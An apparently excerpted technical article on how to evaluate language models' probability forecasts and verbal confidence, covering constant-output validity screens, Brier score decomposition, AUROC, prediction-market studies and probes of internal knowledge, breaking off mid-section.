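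## Scoring the answers: constant output first, calibration second

A Brier score or a calibration chart is hard to interpret if the model gave the same number most of the time, so an evaluator should look at the raw numbers before assessing calibration.

### Counting the numbers

The evaluator needs to know how many different values the model used, which value was most common, and what share of the answers had it. Checking this requires no outcomes, so the evaluator can do it on the day the answers arrive. The check is most informative when repeated for each group of questions, as in this invented example.

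| Group | Questions | Distinct values | Commonest value | Share at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the facts | 60 | 17 | 5% | 22% |
| Model lacks the facts | 60 | 3 | 5% | 88% |
| Prompt supplies the missing facts | 60 | 15 | 90% | 25% |
| All questions | 180 | 19 | 5% | 38% |

The model answered 5% on 38% of all the questions, which is unremarkable if most of the events were unlikely. Separating the questions into groups shows that it answered 5% on almost every question for which it had no relevant knowledge. The groups should be about the same size, because a longer list of questions usually produces more distinct values.

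The evaluator also has to check that the model wrote the numbers. An earlier version of *Screen Before You Interpret* reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stood by its wrong answers more than its right ones. Cacioli had to withdraw that result in November 2026 because the software had logged refusals as confident answers and marked them wrong. In one part of the test, the model had declined 71 of 72 questions.

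### Cacioli's validity screen

Cacioli's April 2026 study of small models turned this kind of inspection into a formal test. It covered seven open models trained to follow instructions, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and gave its confidence, from 0 to 100%, after each answer. The software always chose the most likely next token, so the replies contained no randomness.

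Cacioli preregistered four predictions. One was that, on average, more than 60% of a model's ratings would be 95 or higher. The actual average was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Another was that at least four of the seven models would fail a validity screen, and all seven did.

The idea for the screen comes from personality questionnaires. Someone who ticks "true" for every item still gets a personality profile, but the profile reflects that habit, so psychologists check for such habits before they interpret it. Cacioli's screen counts a rating of 50 or more as high confidence and anything below as low. It then sorts the answers into four cells by confidence (high or low) and correctness (right or wrong), and applies these checks in order.

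| Check | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of ratings on one side of 50 | Fails at once |
| Any of the four cells has fewer than five answers | Too little data to judge |
| At least 95% of ratings on one side of 50 | Warning only |
| At least 50% of right answers have low confidence | Fails if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 40% |
| At least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence | Fails if the lower end of the interval is above 90% |
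| Low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones | Fails if the gap is over five points and its interval excludes zero |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | Reported, with no pass mark |

A model that crosses a threshold without meeting the condition about the interval gets the verdict "indeterminate".

All seven models failed the opening check. Two of them never gave a rating below 50. The study exaggerates slightly in describing their output as a constant, since even the model with the most ratings at 95 or above gave a lower one in about 3% of its replies. Given one right and one wrong answer, each model's confidence also ranked the pair correctly 53% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cacioli answers that a system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs, which is reasonable if the system needs to sort most of its inputs.

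Asking for confidence in words didn't help. When Cacioli tried a scale of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the accuracy of five models fell below 5%. The prompt as printed asks only for a confidence class, so these models may have stopped answering the questions.

The study was limited to small, compressed models, one type of question and one minimal prompt. A longer prompt or some randomness might have produced more varied ratings. The models also failed to give a readable reply more often when they were right (18.8%) than when they were wrong (10.1%).

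### The November correction

Cacioli's November 2026 revision weakens the verdict that all seven models failed, mainly because that verdict relied on a cut at 50. It doesn't weaken the finding that their ratings piled up near 100. The revision applied the amended screen to 33 models, many of them much larger, that had answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. With the cut at 50, 24 of the 33 failed. With the cut between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. The median model gave 91% of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, so nearly all of its answers fall above a cut at 50. Failing at that cut shows that 50 can't be used as a threshold for accepting a model's answers, but the ratings may still contain information higher up the scale.

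Passing is also weak evidence. Gemma 3 12B passed with the cutoff at 95, even though its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 50.5% of the time.

Cacioli's revised screen drops the opening check that failed all seven small models. This is an improvement, because a very accurate model can rightly give high confidence almost every time. At least one of the seven failed only because of that check, since it had high confidence on 94.9% of its wrong answers, just under the 95% threshold. A model now passes only if its confidence measurably tracks whether it is right. Without that condition, the screen passed up to half of simulated models whose confidence was random.

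The screen also needs more wrong answers than many tests provide. To establish that a model is confident about everything, an evaluator needs at least 35 errors if the model had high confidence on all of them, and 139 if it had high confidence on 95%. Of 20 leading models that chose whether to keep or withdraw each of 452 answers, ten made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 verdicts came out the same at least 90% of the time.

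Verdicts also didn't carry over from one format to another. Models whose percentage ratings tracked their errors well were no better or worse than others at withdrawing wrong answers and keeping right ones. An evaluator therefore has to run the screen with the prompt, task and threshold that the model will be used with.

### Changing the screen for event probabilities

Cacioli built the screen for a model's confidence in its own answers. Applying it to events means replacing "right" and "wrong" with "happened" and "did not happen", and dropping the cutoff at 50. In the earlier example, the informed model's recalibrated forecasts were 10% for 100 ministers in secure posts, of whom 10 left, and 40% for 100 in insecure posts, of whom 40 left. All the forecasts are below 50%, so every minister who left had a "low" forecast and the model fails the screen.

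With the cut at 25%, the same model passes easily. It gave probabilities above the cut to 40 of the 50 ministers who left and 60 of the 150 who stayed. The evaluator should choose the cut in advance, and the natural choice is the probability at which someone would act. For example, an analyst might investigate every minister with at least a 25% chance of leaving.

A repeated value is also weaker evidence of a problem when the model is predicting events than when it is rating its own answers. A model that is right 70% of the time can't justify giving 95% confidence to nearly every answer, but a model that gives 5% to most of a list of unlikely events may be correct. No fixed share of repeated values can serve as a pass mark, so the evaluator should compare the groups of questions. Just as scoring answers requires enough errors, scoring event predictions requires enough events that happened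 and enough that didn't. If 5% of events happen, a set of 100 questions contains only about five that did, which is too few to judge how the model treats them.

### Splitting the Brier score

After the numbers pass inspection, the next step is to split the Brier score into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard split in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn to judge probabilities, derives it in a few lines.

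Put all the questions that received the same stated probability into one group. In group *k*, the model stated *p*ₖ and the events happened with frequency *q*ₖ. The group contains a share *w*ₖ of all the questions. By the earlier formula for a constant forecast, the Brier score within the group is

*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) + (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

The overall score is the average over the groups, weighted by size. If *b* is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes is *b*(1 − *b*). It equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

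*b*(1 − *b*) = Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) + Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)².

Solving this for the variance within the groups and substituting it gives

Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The formula's three parts are the calibration error, the resolution and the variance of the outcomes. A lower calibration error is better, as is a higher resolution, which the formula subtracts.

The usual names for these terms can be misleading. Most papers call the calibration error "reliability", although a high value is bad, and call the outcome variance "uncertainty". *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes the outcome variance as irreducible, and it is fixed in the sense that it depends only on the questions. But it does not measure how much of the uncertainty is beyond anyone's knowledge, since a forecaster who knew every outcome would have a resolution equal to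 the outcome variance and a Brier score of zero.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows why the split matters. Of 100 questions, 20 resolve "yes". Model A gives all 100 questions a 5% probability of "yes". Model B gives 95% to 30 questions, of which 15 resolve "yes", and 5% to the other 70, of which 5 resolve "yes".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1825 | 0.1825 |
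| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error in the split | 0.0225 | 0.0611 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0386 |
| Outcome variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score after perfect recalibration | 0.16 | 0.121 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The two most common measures do not distinguish the models. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the frequency, with each group weighted by size. For Model A, the gap is 15 points on every question. For Model B, it is 45 points on 30 questions and about two points on the other 70, which also averages 15.

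The split squares the gaps, so Model B's large errors count for more and its calibration looks worse than Model A's. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would prefer Model A, which returned the same number every time.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert explains the parts more intuitively, as differences between scores. The calibration error is how much perfect recalibration would lower the score. For Model B, recalibration replaces 95% with 50% and 5% with about 7%, which lowers the score from 0.1825 to 0.121. The resolution is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always stating the base rate, here 0.16 minus 0.121. Recalibrating Model A turns every 5% into 20%, which is the base rate, so its score can't fall below 0.16.

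A default answer would produce Model A's pattern. Model B has information but badly overstates it. The zero does not prove that Model A lacked information, because it may have had some that its stated numbers did not reflect.

### Comparing with constant forecasts

A Brier score of 0.1825 means little until the evaluator compares it with the score of a constant forecast on the same questions. Three constants are useful for this comparison.

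| Constant forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| The base rate, 20% | 0.16 |
| The model's commonest value, 5% | 0.1825 |

Both models beat a constant forecast of 50%, which is easy when most events don't happen, but neither beats a constant forecast of the base rate, which requires useful information about individual events. Comparing a model's score with the score for always giving its most common value shows whether its other answers helped. Model B's most common value is also 5%, and its score is exactly what it would have been if it had given 5% every time it gave 95%. Half of its 95% forecasts came true, so the gains from those cancel the losses from the other half.

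Many studies report the comparison as a skill score, the percentage by which the forecaster improves on the constant. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, calls the constant a "lazy" forecaster to beat. Both models have a skill score of −14% against the base rate, so a negative score can mean either that a model has no information or that it uses its information badly.

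Nobody knows the base rate in advance, so a fairer comparison is the rate from similar questions that resolved earlier.

### Measuring how well the model ranks events

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the probabilities rank events. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. The 66% figure for Qwen2.5-72B, from Dai and colleagues' data, was an AUROC of 0.66.

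In the example, pairing each of the 20 events that happened with each of the 80 that did not makes 1,600 pairs. Model A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B ranks 975 pairs correctly and ties on 550, so its AUROC is (975 + 275)/1,600, or 0.78.

An evaluator should report both AUROC and resolution, because each misses something. AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every probability would leave it unchanged. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* points out that resolution does not measure whether the events that happened got the higher probabilities. A model that gave 0% to every event that happened and 100% to every event that did not would have the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of zero.

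Calibration, resolution and AUROC together can't show how many of a model's answers are defaults. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters on events that happen half the time. The first gives 50% to two-thirds of the events, and 0% or 100% to the rest. The second gives about 21% to half of the events and 79% to the other half. Both have a resolution of 0.083, and their AUROCs are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.79. The first forecaster might know a third of the answers and default to 50% for the rest, but an evaluator would notice this only by counting how often each value appears. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the threshold for acting. Someone who acts on any probability above 25% does better with the first, and someone who acts above 50% does better with the second.

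### Resolution by chance

Random numbers will show some resolution in a small test, because the events in each group never happen at exactly the same rate. With *K* groups and *N* questions, the average resolution of random numbers is about

(*K* − 1)/*N* × *b*(1 − *b*).

For 100 questions with an outcome variance of 0.16, ten groups produce about 0.014 by chance. Twenty groups produce about 0.030, not far below Model B's 0.039. Language models in Dai and Wang's study used 15 to 28 different values each, so a default that varies randomly between 3% and 8% could look informative.

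Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated about 350 random forecasts, sorted them into ten groups and got a resolution of 0.009. The formula gives an average of 0.006 for that case, and a result of 0.009 is well within the normal range. Their simulated market prices had a resolution of 0.058. (The leaderboard in the same paper lists real models such as Claude Opus 4.5, but those scores are also simulated and are not evidence about the models.)

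A simple check is to shuffle the outcomes among the questions at random many times, recalculate the resolution each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real figure. Model B's result would pass. It used only two groups, for which chance produces a resolution of about 0.002. After a shuffle, its 30 forecasts of 95% would have six "yes" outcomes on average, and 15 or more in fewer than one shuffle in 100,000.

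The other parts of the split are also unreliable in small samples. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard calculation overestimates the calibration error, underestimates the outcome variance, and can err in either direction on resolution, and that no way of splitting the score removes all of these biases. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the standard split also overstates what recalibration could achieve. Model B's 0.121 is a best case because the corrections were chosen using the same outcomes they were scored on.

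Comparing two forecasters takes more questions than many studies have. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to detect a true difference of 0.02 in Brier score between a forecaster and the market price, and about 1,400 to detect a difference of 0.01. They assume that the forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points and that about half of the events happen.

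### How to group the forecasts

Researchers often sort forecasts into ten equal bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. That hides differences among low probabilities, where most forecasts fall when few events happen. Suppose a model gives 1% to 100 events, of which one happens, and 9% to another 100, of which nine happen. Both sets land in the same bin, so the measured resolution is zero, although the model correctly rated the second set nine times as likely as the first. Errors in opposite directions within a bin can also cancel out and make calibration look better than it is.

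Giving each stated value its own group avoids this, and is practical because models use so few values. But having more groups raises the measured resolution by chance, so the evaluator should merge values that appear only a few times with neighbouring values. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the outcomes and check whether a different choice changes the conclusion.

Another formula avoids groups altogether. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, writes the Brier score as

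(σ*F* − σ*Y*)² + 2(σ*F*σ*Y* − σ*FY*) + (μ*F* − μ*Y*)²,

where *F* stands for the forecasts and *Y* for the outcomes, μ is an average, σ with one letter is a standard deviation, and σ*FY* is the covariance, which measures how far forecasts and outcomes move together. The first term is a penalty for forecasts that vary more or less than the outcomes do, the middle one for an imperfect correlation between them, and the last for an average that is too high or too low.

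| Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount of variation | 0.160 | 0.0002 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0 | 0.168 |
| Wrong average | 0.0225 | 0.014 |

A constant forecast is easy to spot because it has zero variation, so the whole outcome variance appears as a penalty. The formula alone isn't enough to detect missing information, since random numbers could vary by the right amount and be penalised only for their lack of correlation with the outcomes.

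### Pooling hides a partial default

The most important choice is whether to score all the questions together. In another invented example, a model has the facts on 100 questions and lacks them on 100 others, and 20 of the events in each set happen. Where it has the facts, it gives 80% to 20 events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. Where it lacks them, it gives 5% to all 100 events.

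| | Has the facts | Lacks the facts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.126 |
| Constant base rate | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0 | 0.040 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The pooled scores look like those of a decent forecaster, with a small calibration error and a score 21% better than the base rate. They don't show that half of the answers contain no information about the events. Detecting this requires calculating the split separately for each group of questions, which shrinks the samples and worsens the problem of chance resolution.

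### What studies of prediction markets report

Several recent studies score models on questions from prediction markets and compare them with the base rate. The largest discussed here, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), drew 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and gave six models only the text of each question, with no news or search. The results below are for about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

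| Model | Brier score | Constant base rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

The four Claude models were significantly better than the base rate, Qwen2.5-7B was significantly worse, and Qwen2.5-32B did not differ significantly from it. Specialised systems in late 2026 do much better, but they also search for information.

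Li and colleagues publish the full split only for Claude Opus and don't specify the version. They compare questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which the model could have seen in training, with questions that resolved later.

| | By the end of 2024 | From 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome variance | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

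On the later questions, perfect recalibration would improve the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Resolution accounts for only about 16% of the outcome variance. Most of the error therefore comes from information that the stated probabilities did not reflect, some of which nobody could have had, rather than from miscalibration.

The Brier score is better for the later questions because the model's calibration error was lower and the outcomes had a smaller variance. The model's probabilities were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but this drop in resolution is uncertain because the intervals for the two periods overlap.

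Li and colleagues suspect that the models stay near the base rate when an event is new to them. Their evidence is that the correlation between different models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on the earlier questions to 0.62 on the later ones. This fits their explanation, but models that shared the same real information would also make similar errors. The study doesn't include a count of how often each model gave its most common number, which would be a more direct test.

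The June 2025 boundary suits only the models with the earliest cutoffs. About 480 of Sonnet 4.6's roughly 1,150 later questions resolved before its own stated cutoff of January 2026, although it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues would also need a base rate for each topic to support their conclusion that a question's topic matters more than the choice of Claude model. They base it on Brier scores, which differ more between topics than between models (Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.208 on sport), but a topic on which few events happen has a low outcome variance and therefore a low score, whatever the model knows.

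### When the number means something else

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market. About 40% of the questions resolved "yes". Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast at the base rate, by about 6%. The other four scored between 41% and 80% worse, and GPT-5.2 was last.

We can calculate the split from Nel's table, which groups the forecasts into ten bins. For Claude Opus 4.5, the calibration error is 0.020, the resolution 0.034 and the outcome variance 0.241. With that many questions and bins, random forecasts would have a resolution of about 0.007, so the model had some information about the events.

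GPT-5.2's result is probably misleading because the model appears to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for a number expressing confidence that the answer is "yes". The model's published accuracy figures imply that it answered "yes" 69 times and "no" 231 times, yet only one of its 300 numbers was below 50. If this interpretation is right, a 90 after "no" meant a 10% chance of "yes", but the scoring treated it as a 90% chance.

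The split supports this reading. The numbers as Nel scored them have a resolution of 0.004, which is what random numbers would have. The model's plain "yes" and "no" answers have a resolution of about 0.014. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, since it gave 177 numbers below 50 and answered "no" about 190 times. Nel concludes that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse, but a mix-up between stated confidence and stated probability could explain the result.

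An evaluator can catch this mistake before calculating any score, by checking that the numbers below 50% belong to the answers of "no".

### Market prices and memory as comparisons

Some studies compare models with market prices as well as constants. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses questions from Manifold and lists each model's Brier score, accuracy and AUROC. It warns that the closing price is an unfair comparison, because traders can use news up until the question resolves, while the model's information stops at its training cutoff. A model that loses to the closing price may just have older information.

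Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, argue that a Brier score combines calibration errors with failures of memory. To separate the two, they asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024. Each model gave a probability and indicated whether it remembered the event and how it turned out. Between 21% and 33% of replies, depending on the model, contained no remembered outcome.

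Their published breakdown of the Brier score contains an error. For Claude Opus 4.7, they report a calibration error of 0.010, a resolution of 0.003 and an outcome variance of 0.211. Those parts give a Brier score of 0.218, but the reported score is 0.102. Small differences can arise because forecasts within a bin are not identical, but this gap is too large to explain that way. If the other figures are right, the resolution must be about 0.12. The reported 0.003 would suggest that the model had almost no information about the events, but it remembered many of the outcomes. The other three models' figures have the same problem.

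The study's comparison of wrong and missing memories does not depend on that split. For each question, Bhaskara and colleagues found the ten most similar past questions and checked what the model remembered about them. A model that remembered the wrong outcome for all ten would have a squared error about 0.20 higher than one that remembered all ten outcomes correctly but got some details wrong. A model that remembered none of the outcomes would have an error about 0.07 higher than that same baseline. These are associations, and thin coverage in the training data could cause both the bad memories and the bad forecasts. Still, a false memory may do more damage than a missing one because it can move the forecast far from the model's usual number, in the wrong direction.

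## Knowledge that does not reach the number

A model may have information about the answers even if it gives the same number to every question or gives a cautious number at odds with its own reasoning. Scores can't reveal this, because the only part of the model's output they use is the number it wrote. An evaluator can look for the information in the model's reasoning, its repeated answers, the probabilities of other numbers it might have written, and its internal activity.

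Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example. They showed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its token probabilities always favored "yes" over "no", but the preference was stronger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. When the researchers moved the cutoff for answering "yes" to a value fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

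They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The probe ranked the pairs correctly 96% of the time. A default of 5% could hide information in the same way, if 5% is always the model's most likely answer but 20% becomes a more likely answer for ministers who are in trouble.

### Reading the reasoning

The easiest method is to check whether the stated probability follows from the model's reasoning. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an audit by the forecasting company FutureSearch, in which expert forecasters examined 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6.

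One question, posed in October 2025, was whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. More than 2 million people ended up voting. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries, which gives an estimate of 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% probability of more than 1.3 million ballots.

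An unstable ratio is a reason to doubt the estimate, but doubt alone doesn't justify a forecast of 25%. If the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below 1.34 million, the chance of exceeding 1.3 million is more than 50%, however uncertain the estimate is. With a typical error of 20%, for example, the chance is about 56%. To forecast less than 50%, the agent needed a reason to expect fewer voters, and Schwarz reports none. The calculation was also far off, because the true ratio was at least 1.8, but a forecast based on it would still have had a squared error of about 0.19 instead of 0.56.

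The other published cases are less clear. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto by the end of the year, although it had described how this could happen and cited a precedent. The council adopted one in November in the way the agent had described. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the US or Venezuela would confirm direct contact, after noting that escalation creates pressure to talk, and Donald Trump then called Nicolás Maduro. But a forecaster can describe how an event might happen and still rightly think it unlikely. In the remaining case, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and it lost about 5%. The number followed from the reasoning, but the reasoning was one-sided, with seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election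 result that supported the peso.

Cases picked from the worst errors can't show how often this happens. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives 1,000 events an 8% chance. About 80 will happen, and those 80 forecasts, each with a squared error of 0.85, will rank among the agent's worst. Many of them will include a paragraph about how the event could happen, and readers who know the outcome will notice that paragraph more easily.

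The audit also doesn't show that timidity is the agent's main problem. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, the experts found that top agents failed mainly in their reasoning. The agents misjudged leaders' incentives, whether leaders would carry out their plans, and how institutions work. Timidity also differs between models. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast the results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities below the rate at which events occurred, while GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities above it.

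To measure how often a model's stated probability disagrees with its reasoning, an evaluator could take a random sample of forecasts, remove the final numbers and hide the outcomes. Readers would then estimate the probability that the reasoning supports. If their estimates score better than the model's, the reasoning contained information that the model's numbers did not. *rTaste* made a related comparison between agents that had designed experiments and a model that had read only the source paper and descriptions of the planned experiments. The agents had read more, but their forecasts of the results were not measurably better. The difference in Brier score was 0.006 in the agents' favor, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse.

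### Asking many times

A model can give different probabilities when asked the same question again, so repeated answers can reveal differences that a single answer hides. In an invented example, an evaluator asks about two ministers, one secure and one insecure, 20 times each in separate conversations. For the secure minister, the model answers 5% in 19 conversations and 10% in one. For the insecure minister, it answers 5% in 12 conversations and 20% in eight. The most common answer is 5% for both, but the averages are about 5% and 11%.

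Sampling several replies may improve confidence estimates only slightly in practice. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify texts and state its confidence. Averaging the stated confidence over four replies gave an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.661 for a single reply. Measuring confidence by how often the four replies chose the same label gave a lower AUROC of 0.573.

Agreement between replies also depends on how much randomness the evaluator allows, so a given level of agreement has no fixed meaning. When Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) varied the randomness for a forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the share of replies that gave the model's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% over most of the range, and stated confidence stayed near 50%.

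In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly every trivia answer the highest confidence, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. Counting how many of ten sampled answers to each question were correct gave an AUROC of 0.999, but that count requires the answer key, so it doesn't show how well repeated sampling works without one. Without the key, an evaluator can count only how often the answers agree, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times. Two signals that don't need the key for the question being tested still did better than the stated confidence. The spread of probabilities over the first token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe had 0.805.

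### The numbers a model might have written

When a model writes "5%", it has also assigned probabilities to other numbers. An evaluator with access to these can calculate an average from a single reply, weighting each candidate number *n* by the probability *P*(*n*) that the model would write it:

average = Σ *n* × *P*(*n*).

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes what may be the first forecasting system to combine the candidate numbers instead of taking the most likely one.

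When a model writes numbers one digit at a time, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a study of model decisions, calculates the probability of a two-digit number by multiplying the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second given the first. It counts a single digit as the answer only if the reply ends there. The distinction matters for default values such as 5% and 50%, which begin with the same digit. If the first digit is "5" with a probability of 0.8, and the model then stops three times out of four and otherwise adds a zero, 5% has a probability of 0.6 and 50% has a probability of 0.2.

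Merdjanovska and colleagues used a shortcut because the services they considered return probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit the model actually wrote. Suppose a model would write 15% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4. The correct average is 25%. If the model writes 15%, the shortcut uses 5 as the second digit for both candidates, so it counts 40% as 45% and gives an average of 27%. The error is usually small because the first digit contributes most of the number's value.

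Many services return no token probabilities, and others return only some. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. The collective-action study excludes any case in which the returned probabilities of valid answers total less than 90%, which is a sensible rule for forecasts too.

Finer-grained confidence scores are not necessarily more informative. With this method, Qwen3-32B's confidence took many more distinct values, but across four datasets the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the calibration error barely changed. The main benefit was a wider choice of cutoffs, which let a user reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

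The weights in the average describe how likely the model is to write each number. If it would write 5% half the time and 95% the other half, the average is 50%, even though the model would never write 50%. Wagner and Abend (2025, *Express Your Doubts*) argue against treating token probabilities as probabilities of events, because different stages of training push a model towards different output distributions. They recommend having the model write the probability as part of its answer.

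The answer format can also distort a probability, even when the model has all the information it needs. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on problems whose prompts gave enough information to work out the exact probability. Jev was off by 24 percentage points on average when it chose between "True" and "False", but by only eight when it judged the statement directly. Porcedda suggests that the choice format drops an "uncertain" share and rescales the rest, so that 40% true, 37% uncertain and 23% false becomes 63% true. A curve based on this idea fits the data fairly well, but that doesn't show that Jev has an "uncertain" category.

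### Probes on forecasting models

Sarfati and colleagues looked inside forecasting models for knowledge missing from the models' written output. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a certain hearing, and most prompts included news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and an estimate of the chance that the answer was correct, so the study concerns stated confidence.

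The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity while it reasoned, whether its answer would be correct. They tried all 36 layers (the successive stages of the model's computation) and several ways of summarising the activity. The probe they chose uses how different parts of the activity in layer 21 vary together late in the reasoning. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, without changing the models.

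| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident. When it stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe was better calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it did not reveal knowledge missing from the stated number, and the result looks like ordinary miscalibration. The calibration comparison also favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on outcomes and left the stated confidence uncorrected. In a separate test on mathematics, they recalibrated one model's stated confidence, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125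 compared with 0.143).

The GLM models offer better evidence of unexpressed knowledge, because the probes ranked answers better than the stated confidence did. Part of this advantage could come from the probes detecting an answer or probability already mentioned in the reasoning. When the researchers removed those cases, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

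They also tested whether the written reasoning shows what influenced a forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time and compared the new forecasts with the originals, averaging three replies for each. The stated confidence moved by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between replies to the same prompt. The probe's output still shifted in the same direction as the stated confidence in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

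The 23% is a rough figure. The researchers measured changes in reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss one decisive sentence, and an average of three replies can move five points by chance. But the test shows that information can affect the number without visibly changing the explanation, so an evaluator can't assume a model lacks a fact just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

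A larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, also answered without being allowed to reason. On the main test set, its immediate answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence was almost the same either way. The researchers then measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. Its immediate answers were right 54% of the time in the third of questions with the least spread and 9% of the time in the third with the most, where reasoning raised accuracy only to 13%. When an immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the candidates, as expected when information is missing.

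### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is connected to its processing of the answer, which suggests that it is not only a habit of writing certain numbers. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, asked for its confidence, and altered its internal activity at chosen points in the text.

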